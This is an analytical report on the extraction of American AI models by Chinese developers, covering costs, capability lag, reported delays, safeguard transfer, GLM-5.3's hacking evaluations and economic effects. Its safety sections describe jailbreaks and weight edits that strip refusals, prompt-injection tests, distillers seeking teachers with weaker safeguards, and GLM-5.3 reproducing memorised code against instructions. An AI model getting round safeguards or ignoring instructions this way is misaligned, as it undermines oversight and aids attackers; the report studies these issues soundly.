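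The number of tokens per exchange is a guess, and the total probably counts a lot of text more than once. When a model works on a long coding task, the developer's software normally sends the whole conversation with every new request. In a session of 40 exchanges that each add 500 tokens of new text, the first exchange contains 500 tokens, the second 1,000 and the last 20,000. The total is 410,000 tokens, or about 10,000 per exchange, which matches the lower estimate, but only 20,000 of those tokens are distinct text. If most of the extraction looked like this, the 160 to 400 billion tokens would include only about 8 to 20 billion tokens of distinct text, which would still be at least twice what DeepSeek used for R1.

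The same estimate gives implausibly high results when applied to Anthropic's September figures. About 190 million exchanges would contain 1.9 to 4.8 trillion tokens, which is roughly an eighth to a third of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3 and more than anyone needs for fine-tuning. Either the typical exchange was much shorter, or the developers used most of the replies for something else, as Anthropic says Zhipu did. The NSA, CISA and FBI give a looser figure of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which is consistent with almost any average length.

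Even an exact count of distinct tokens would be a poor measure of the gain from extraction. In the s1 experiment, training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples worked about as well as training on all 59,000. A developer that extracts a hundred times as much text may therefore teach its model a hundred times as many skills, or mostly repeat the same ones. The count is better evidence of how much text the developer was willing to pay for.

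### The $5.6 million figure and the price of data

DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is the most quoted number in the debate about money. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the figure and R1's scores together helped wipe almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in one day. DeepSeek calculated it in its technical report on V3 by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and SFT and RL together took 5,000, worth $10,000.

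The agencies object that this figure for the final run omits the "true cost" of the data DeepSeek acquired through distillation. "True cost" could mean two things.

The cost of extraction could mean what DeepSeek paid, or would have paid, for the data. At the launch price of OpenAI's o1, $60 per million tokens of output, 4 billion tokens would cost $240,000, about 4% of the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training V3. At GPT-4o's price of $10, they would cost $40,000. A dataset ten times as large, at o1's price, would bring the total to about $8 million. DeepSeek may have bought more, but the answers would have to cost an enormous amount before the model no longer counted as cheap to train.

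Alternatively, "true cost" could mean what it would have taken to develop the same abilities without a teacher. DeepSeek gave a partial answer for R1's kind of reasoning in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, which put the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 on top of V3 at $294,000. By that account, the successful RL runs cost roughly as much as 4 billion tokens of o1's output would have. The figure understates what DeepSeek spent, since it leaves out failed runs and the salaries of the people who worked out the method. Still, the comparison suggests that in 2025 a follower's largest saving was on research into what works, rather than on the final run.

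Buying data is more expensive now, but still cheap by industry standards. Claude Opus output had a list price of $25 per million tokens in early 2026, so the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have taken would cost $2.5 million. The actual cost was probably lower, because input tokens cost less than output tokens and the agencies say Chinese developers saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams.

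Another financial advantage, according to Lambert, is that a company using an API pays only for what it uses. To generate synthetic data itself, it would have to buy a large cluster of chips or commit to renting one. The Olmo team, which had no such cluster, used millions of chip-hours of donated supercomputer and cloud time to make synthetic data for Olmo 3. At $2 per chip-hour, that time would be worth several million dollars, comparable to the whole published cost of V3's final run.

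Nobody has published a comparison of a Chinese developer's full budget with and without extraction. The closest evidence comes from Epoch AI, which reports that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. So whatever they have taken from American models, they still bear most of the cost of research.

### Whether the finished model is as good

The White House memo of April 2026 said that models built by extraction fall short of the originals and only appear comparable on selected tests. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that this had been true until a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, and gives the cybersecurity ability of Zhipu's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

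Kimi K3 is a stronger test because it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in July 2026. Early assessments put it level with Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the results. Dylan Patel of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis credited a small, talented team and its strong research on RL, model design and data. Neither had seen how Moonshot trained the model, so these are informed impressions.

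K3 was also less of a bargain than its origin might suggest. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, found that it used a great many tokens. It cost an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8, so customers got only part of whatever Moonshot saved on training.

Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models in particular. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune these models to a chosen set of tests, leaving them weaker elsewhere. Lambert says Chinese developers approach benchmarks differently from American ones, which makes their models look a little closer to the frontier than they are. Broader indexes still show a clear gap. In late November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one index that combines many tests, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47. Part of that gap comes from a recent change in the index's method,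 which put Chinese models slightly further behind.

### How many months behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the lag usually measure how long ago the best American model could do what the best Chinese model can do now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts this backward-looking gap with the forward-looking one, the time a Chinese developer will need to reach today's American level. The forward-looking gap is the one that matters for policy, but it has to be forecast.

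Epoch AI has tracked the backward gap since 2023 with an index combining many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute compared leading Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones in mid-2026, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated the gap after the release of Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collected later figures, including one from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

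| Estimate | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | best Chinese and best US models | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute, for most of 2025 | open-weight Chinese and closed US models | 6 to 10 |
| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed US models | 4 to 7 |
| CFR, after Kimi K3 | China and the United States in general | 6 to 8 |
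| Mozilla, September 2026 | open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI, as reported by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware, late November 2026 | Chinese models and the frontier, after new restrictions | up to 9 |

These figures agree fairly well, but each is imprecise. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so the measured gap jumps whenever either side releases one. The scores are uncertain too. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2, released ten days earlier, scored 144.6. Given the ranges Epoch AI gives for the two scores, the true difference could be under 2 points or over 16. Release dates also distort the gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs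 quickly, and adds two months to the US lead to allow for this.

Some accusers treat Chinese models' lag behind American ones as evidence of extraction. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that since early 2025 the lag has stayed at a few months with suspicious regularity. It suggests that this pattern comes from a cycle in which each new American model is used to train the next Chinese one, rather than from independent innovation.

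Such a cycle would produce a steady lag, but there are other possible causes. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the follower stays the same number of months behind without copying anything. Epoch AI weakly guesses that this is what happened, because the compute gap has not changed much. Followers also learn from published research and from seeing what is possible. After OpenAI released o1, several developers produced reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic, which had no need to copy o1's text, took about two weeks.

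### Turning compute into months

The best-known estimate of the time saved comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank. As ChinaTalk summarises it, leading American developers have about 16 times the compute of Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. That advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. The institute estimated that distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months, using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

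80,000 Hours describes the same effect as equal to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two versions fit together if every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. If $R$ is the ratio of American to Chinese compute and $m$ is the factor by which distillation multiplies the value of Chinese compute, the lag in months is

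$$L = 3.25 \, \log_2 \frac{R}{m}$$

With $R = 16$, the results for different values of $m$ are:

| Compute multiplier from distillation | Months saved | Remaining lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0 | 13 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 2.2 |

Epoch AI's "several-fold" saving falls in the middle of this table, but the match is not independent confirmation because both estimates rely on the R1 experiments. Those experiments measured small student models on a few mathematics and science tests.

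The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the multiplier from the actual lag. If the lag is seven months and the compute ratio is 16, the net effect of everything that helps or hinders Chinese developers is a multiplier of 3.6. If the lag is nine months, as ChinaTalk suspects, the multiplier falls to 2.3. With a lag of seven months and Epoch AI's ratio of ten, it is 2.2. Modest changes in the inputs can therefore reduce the estimate by more than a third.

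Other causes besides distillation also contribute to this multiplier. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list smuggled chips, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning researchers and the everyday use of American models at work, as well as China's own talent and data. ChinaTalk gives a similar list and adds the benefit of waiting, since the tasks and datasets that leading developers buy at a premium often sell for much less a few months later. It concludes that following the leaders is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months in total. But if the Institute for Progress is right about distillation, its 6.5 months and the observed lag already add up to the full 13, which leaves no room for a benefit from these other channels unless Chinese developers also have handicaps that offset it. They may well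 have such handicaps, including fewer experiments and weaker hiring. The estimate for distillation alone could be too high or too low.

A less formal estimate is consistent with this. Hindustan Times puts the current gap at three to six months and reports that Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks it could almost double without distillation. If he is right, distillation narrows the gap by slightly less than three to six months.

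### The delays reported in November 2026

American companies tightened their defences in the autumn of 2026, giving a first indication of what happens when extraction becomes harder. On 26 November Reuters reported delays at two Chinese developers, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. One of them, Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Zhipu still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but a new US rule on overseas computing could delay the launch until early 2027 or later.

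Moonshot had slowed down too. One source said that getting training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become harder, and that Moonshot had begun extracting it from Google's and Meta's models instead, according to Boursorama's *Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*, a French version of the Reuters report.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. It expects the interval to stretch to twelve months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, which would put K4 in about the middle of 2027. Moonshot is unusually exposed to such a loss because it rents the chips it trains on, mostly from foreign suppliers. The extra six months therefore reflect the value of chips to Moonshot, not the value of distillation.

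The only dated evidence on distillation itself is that Zhipu delayed a release from November to, it hopes, the end of the year. That is a delay of about a month, and it had other causes too. The effect may grow, because developers can still train on data they collected earlier, and Anthropic says its new measures have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by 90–99%. But Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in the same week, building on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large.

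In June, Millidge's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) strongly disagreed that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to American models. The reported delays are weak evidence against Millidge's view, and Moonshot's quick switch to Google's and Meta's models is weak evidence for it. Neither is conclusive, because the new computing rule took effect on 19 November, a week before the report, and companies had reason to change their plans before then.

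ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could provide another comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that copying Claude would at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly ever let ByteDance get ahead. If ByteDance's models now fell behind those of companies that still extract, that would suggest extraction helps. But ByteDance is far richer than Moonshot or Zhipu and can afford more chips, so it might keep pace even if extraction helps.

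### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A controlled experiment could measure the saving in compute directly. A well-funded laboratory would take one family of pretrained models in several sizes and train three versions of each. The first version would learn only from people's writing and its own successful attempts. The second would also learn from an open-weight model's reasoning, and the third from Claude's. The laboratory would then train every version with RL at several compute budgets and evaluate the results on new tests that no developer could have prepared for.

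For each version, the laboratory would plot the score against the total compute it had used. The saving at a given score $s$ is the ratio

$$m(s) = \frac{C_{\text{without}}(s)}{C_{\text{with}}(s)}$$

where $C$ is the compute needed to reach that score without or with Claude's text. If the ratio is 4 after fine-tuning but falls to 1.2 after a long RL run, the sceptics are right about the frontier. If it stays near 4 on software engineering and long tasks, the accusers are right about the skills that matter most to them. The second version is essential, because a developer that loses Claude would turn to the next best teacher. What it gains from extraction is the difference between Claude and that substitute, which may be much smaller than the difference between Claude and no teacher at all.

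Calendar time is harder to measure, since developers spend much of it deciding what to build and fixing what breaks. The best evidence would come from cutting off some developers from rivals' models before others, with everyone's access to chips unchanged, and comparing how their release dates and scores changed. The tighter defences of autumn 2026 might have provided similar evidence, but the chip rule followed so soon that the two effects overlap.

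## Whether copied models spread dangerous abilities without safeguards

The national-security case against extraction would matter even if copying saved a developer only a few months. In its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic argued that a model distilled without permission gains a frontier model's dangerous abilities but is unlikely to keep its safeguards. The developer may then release the model openly or supply it to armed forces, intelligence services and police, which would make cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass surveillance more likely.

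There is good evidence that at least one Chinese open-weight model now has serious hacking ability and that users can remove its refusals, but much less evidence that distillation is the reason.

### Whether dangerous abilities carry over

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that in its own research a distilled model "can help achieve dangerous capabilities" in biology and hacking, even when the exchanges used to train it contain little about either subject. Anthropic has not published the experiment. Its report doesn't name the distilled model or the tests, and it omits the scores, the number of exchanges and any comparison with a model trained on a different teacher's outputs. It is therefore unclear whether the gain was large or slight.

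The claim is still plausible. A model learns facts about viruses and software in pretraining, and better reasoning helps it use them. In the Shanghai Jiao Tong University experiment, training on mathematical reasoning alone improved a model's planning but made it worse on one set of factual questions. If dangerous subjects follow the same pattern, a student model will gain most where its pretraining already covered the facts.

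A model can also gain general reasoning ability without distillation. R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics, coding and logic, also did well on a graduate-level science test that includes biology. If a model's danger comes from its general reasoning, any method of improving that reasoning carries the risk, including the methods American companies use.

### Why refusals may be lost

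Companies train a commercial model such as Claude to refuse some requests. They also screen requests and replies with separate programs called classifiers, and they can ban an account or demand proof of identity. The classifiers and account rules are not part of the model, so another model trained on its text can't acquire them. The only safeguard it can learn is refusing requests, and for that it needs examples of refusals.

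Developers have a reason to discard the teacher model's refusals. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 exchanges, and 2,000 of the requests are harmful. The teacher refuses 1,900 of these and answers 100. If the developer keeps everything, 95% of the harmful requests in the student's training data are followed by a refusal. If the developer filters out unhelpful replies, only the 100 answered harmful requests remain, and training on them teaches the student to comply. In practice, a developer that wants coding skills would send few harmful requests, so the student would learn little about refusing, with or without filtering.

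Fine-tuning can also weaken a student model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues took models that Meta and OpenAI had trained to refuse such requests and fine-tuned them on ordinary, harmless instructions, including Stanford's Alpaca examples. The models became more willing to answer harmful requests. A developer can repair this damage with its own safety training.

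Good behaviour can transfer too. Berkeley researchers found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers produced less toxic text than before. DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude to write politically inoffensive replies suggests that developers can copy restraint when they want it. Anthropic nevertheless went from saying in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards to saying in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". The later claim is correct for classifiers and account bans but too strong for refusals, and Anthropic has published no test of it.

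### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can also pick up traits from text that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a small GPT model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another test, the student of a model that had learned to behave badly gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, although the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the training data.

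The effect depends on the two models having the same starting point. Suppose both begin with parameters $\theta_0$, and a small change $\varepsilon d$ gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training text respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J d$. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, one small step of size $\eta$ changes its parameters by

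$$\Delta = \eta \varepsilon J^\top J d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \cdot \Delta = \eta \varepsilon \, \lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The last quantity can't be negative, so the step never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. This guarantee doesn't hold if the models start from different parameters, because their outputs then differ mostly for reasons other than the teacher's change. In the experiments, traits generally did not pass between models built on different base models.

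Claude and the Chinese models come from separate pretraining runs, so Claude's traits, including its caution, should not pass to them through unrelated text in this way. Anthropic's claim about biology and hacking needs another explanation, such as better general reasoning.

The same-start condition does hold inside some Chinese developers' own training. Xiaomi and Zhipu, for example, start their specialist models and the student those models teach from the same fine-tuned model. A software security specialist that had lost some of its refusals might pass that loss on to the student, even through harmless tasks. This is a conjecture, but outside researchers could test it on small open models.

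### How Zhipu is said to have trained GLM-5.3 to hack

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the clearest case because Anthropic says the company deliberately sought hacking ability. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu's researchers turned public collections of software flaws into practice challenges. They used the best model from another US company, which Anthropic doesn't name, to solve the challenges, and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

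Zhipu's employees first tried Claude Fable, but its stricter safeguards against hacking degraded the results. Anthropic says they then switched to Opus 4.6 and the other company's model because they judged these to have weaker safeguards, but it does not explain how it learned their reasons. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

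If this account is right, a teacher model's safeguards limit what a distiller can collect, because a refusal contains no solution to copy. But the distiller can switch to another strong model with weaker safeguards.

Zhipu explains the model's abilities differently. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and attributed all its improvement over GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, to more RL and synthetic training environments. According to KrASIA, the company says hacking skills appeared as it trained the model on longer and more varied software projects.

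The two accounts are compatible, because a set of practice challenges with a grader is a synthetic training environment, and rival models could have supplied the first solutions and the grades. The base model did not change, so the improvement must have come from later training, but that doesn't show which parts Zhipu built and which it copied.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

On 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, about four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The model still failed most of the tasks, with success rates of 40.4%, 9.4% and 7.7% on three of CAISI's four benchmarks, according to IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic*.

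Three other organisations tested the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* lists their results. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes the simulated attacks that the security firm Irregular ran. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports the evaluation that Japan's AI Safety Institute published on 30 October.

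| Evaluator | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | complete attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | full control over what a program does | 4% of attempts | Claude Mythos: 6% |
| Irregular | multistage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once each | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar but separate test |
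| Japan's AI Safety Institute | developing attack code | more than double the previous model's ability | none reported |

A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance, so Anthropic's main test doesn't show a clear difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos, the model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Irregular's longer scenarios suggest a larger gap between GLM-5.3 and the best American models.

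Scores on well-known software may also overstate what models can discover for themselves. In one test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Irregular had seen the same behavior in closed models. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so.

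The results also count against the strongest version of the accusation. GLM-5.3 came close to a Mythos model on Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. If there was none, GLM-5.3's ability must have come from other models, from Zhipu's own training, or from both.

Anthropic attributes far more exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, than to Zhipu, although many came too late to have been used to train K3. Yet K3 scored zero on Anthropic's measures, as did DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. CAISI found that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on one benchmark of attack-building, 32% against 24%, but never managed the most serious step, running code of the attacker's choice. Whatever K3 learned from Claude did not give it GLM-5.3's level of hacking ability. GLM-5.3's lead more likely came from specific practice on hacking tasks, regardless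 of who supplied the solutions.

### How the safeguards compare

Fasano and colleagues write that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the testing. It contrasts this temporary arrangement with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

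The released model also refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did, Tom's Hardware reports. But in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got around those refusals 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. After the researchers altered the model's weights to remove the refusals, it refused only 6% of harmful requests.

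That last weakness comes from open release, whether or not the developer distilled the model. Anyone with a model's weights can alter them, including those of the open-weight models that OpenAI publishes. To show that distillation made the problem worse, researchers would need to compare GLM-5.3 with an equally capable open-weight model that was not distilled from a rival's.

CAISI has made the most detailed public comparison, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers the previous model. The results were mixed:

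- **Openly malicious requests about hacking.** GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public methods for getting past refusals. These methods tended to make its answers less detailed.
- **Building attacks step by step.** GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks, which did not have an openly malicious purpose.
- **Sensitive biology.** GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.
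- **Hidden instructions.** CAISI placed commands in emails, documents and calendar entries to hijack the model while it worked. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. Against attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones.

This looks better than what CAISI found for DeepSeek in September 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model at that time answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the US models answered 8%. The two evaluations used different requests, but they suggest that Chinese developers' safeguards vary widely. A tendency for distillation to remove safeguards would not explain this variation, because all of these Chinese models allegedly learned from American ones.

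CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but it tested the US models through commercial services with their external filters active. This fairly measures how easily someone could misuse each product, but it doesn't show whether training on Claude's text strengthened or weakened GLM-5.2's own refusals. To test that, CAISI would have to switch off the US models' filters and compare the models alone.

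### Military users and exposed customers

Anyone can use an open-weight model, including armies and police. Just Security argues that the US government should act to keep extracted abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, which they could reach through China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces. In Anthropic's tests, reported in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously required scarce, highly trained experts.

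Anthropic's evidence about actual users comes from the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded to Claude. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi. The user loaded data on a single person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities, and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally.

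DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers who were building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police. The system included a tool that used national identity numbers to compare people's movements with police records. Another DeepSeek user, whose requests contained working login details for a government database, worked with data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence.

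These cases show that people linked to armed forces and police use Chinese companies' AI services, but not that a distilled model helped them, because the requests were forwarded to Claude itself. Anthropic does not say whether Claude did what the apparent military user asked. If it did, that user got help directly from an American model, despite Anthropic's ban on commercial use in China.

The forwarding was also a security problem for China. It sent surveillance data, police software and a Russian government agency's passwords to an American company, whose investigators examined them. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise, who thought they were using Kimi, exposed internal code and working credentials from several major Chinese companies.

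People outside China were probably affected too. Many of the conversations came through services popular in the United States and Europe that pass requests to a choice of models. The exposed data belonged to hundreds of people and was in at least a dozen languages. In Xiaomi's case, Anthropic found no sign that Americans' data was included.

Customers who knowingly bought access to Claude through a reseller also risked having their private conversations saved and used without their consent. Anthropic says some proxy networks save these conversations and sell them to AI developers, and that SenseTime used such transcripts. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic sees as a sign that it was meant to collect conversations for training.

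### Whether harm becomes more likely

Tom's Hardware doubts that ordinary criminals could afford to use GLM-5.3 for attacks. It calculates that generating 100 million tokens on eight rented chips would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. This probably overstates the cost, because it assumes that the machine writes a single stream of text, when it can handle many at once. Anthropic also reported that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from known flaws for $20.40. Even thousands of dollars would be a modest expense for a criminal group that extorts companies. Tom's Hardware has a better point about Anthropic's motive, since Anthropic competes with cheaper open-weight models.

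Safeguards have not prevented criminals and spies from using Claude itself. Anthropic's September report describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude against Ukrainian and European governments, and extortionists who used it to steal data from companies. Anthropic could still detect these users, ban them and warn the authorities. A developer can do none of this when someone runs its open-weight model on their own machines. The UK's AI Security Institute calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

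The institute also lists benefits such as keeping data private and depending less on a single provider. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. The most important question for them is how long they have before attackers get comparable tools. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

That advantage would have been temporary even without distillation, because Anthropic expected the ability to spread to many other models. If extraction helped Zhipu release GLM-5.3 sooner, it gave defenders less time to make repairs, though nobody has measured how much less. AISI, the UK institute, found a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of distillation from everything else that helps or delays a Chinese developer.

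For biological weapons, the evidence for this argument is much weaker. CAISI's tests show that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive questions more readily than US models, but they don't show that its answers would help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic concedes that laboratory evaluations and benchmarks give only ambiguous evidence of dangerous biological use. Its September cases involved researchers who used Claude for work with both medical and harmful applications, and Anthropic does not regard them as evidence of an imminent threat. In some of these cases, Claude's biological filter allowed the work by design, because it targets known weapons rather than research on new compounds.

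## What extraction does to competition, investment and chip export controls

The economic case against extraction is that American companies pay for research and their competitors profit from it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic called this a "massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors" in its June 2026 letter to two senators. Six months earlier, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told a Senate committee that Chinese developers "freeload" on American investment.

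Economists call it a free-rider problem when others can use the results of research without sharing its cost. The company that does the research may then earn too little to justify doing more.

### A leader and a follower in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a leader spends $1.2 billion on research and training for a new model. Without competition, the model brings in $150 million a month above its running costs for twelve months, until a newer model replaces it. That totals $1.8 billion, leaving the leader a profit of $600 million.

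A follower spends $20 million on queries and $180 million on a smaller training run. It arrives $t$ months after the leader with a cheaper model that can do a share $c$ of the work customers pay the leader for. From then on the leader loses that share of its monthly income, because customers either leave or demand a lower price. Its profit, in millions of dollars, is

$$600 - 150\,c\,(12 - t)$$

| Share of the work the follower's model can do | Follower arrives after 9 months | After 6 months | After 3 months |
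|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 465 | 330 | 195 |
| 60% | 330 | 60 | −210 |
| 90% | 195 | −210 | −615 |

If the follower arrives after six months and can do 60% of the work, the leader loses $540 million of income. Suppose half of that goes to customers as lower prices and the follower keeps the other half. The follower then makes $70 million after costs, compared with the leader's $60 million, and spends only a sixth as much. A leader that expects a loss will spend less on its next model, so customers will wait longer for better models and followers will have less to copy.

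A follower would probably catch up eventually without copying, so extraction shortens the lead only by the time it saves the follower. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months in July 2026 and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation. In the example, a lead of a year or more would preserve the whole $600 million. Chhabra's estimate is roughly in line with the Institute for Progress's, but it comes from a company that was asking for tighter controls.

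How much a follower can copy depends partly on how long the tasks are. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, explains why imitation works badly on long tasks. If a student model departs from its teacher's path with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, the chance of at least one departure in $n$ steps is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At 1% per step, that is about 10% over ten steps and 87% over 200. A student trained only by imitation has seen few examples of how to recover. Followers should therefore find it easier to copy a chat assistant than an agent that works for hours, unless they add reinforcement learning (RL) of their own.

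### What prices, revenue and investment show

The price of using AI models has fallen steeply. The investment research company Morningstar calculates that the cost of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

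Copying can explain only part of this, because American companies also undercut one another. In a comparison by Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5. It cost only $640 with Grok 4.5, a somewhat weaker model from Elon Musk's xAI. DeepSeek's R1 was a much bigger shock in January 2025, when it cost $2.19 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

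Leading AI developers' revenue has so far grown despite extraction. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $376 million in early 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. It reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, but quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to OpenAI's impressive new model and to Claude models that users disliked.

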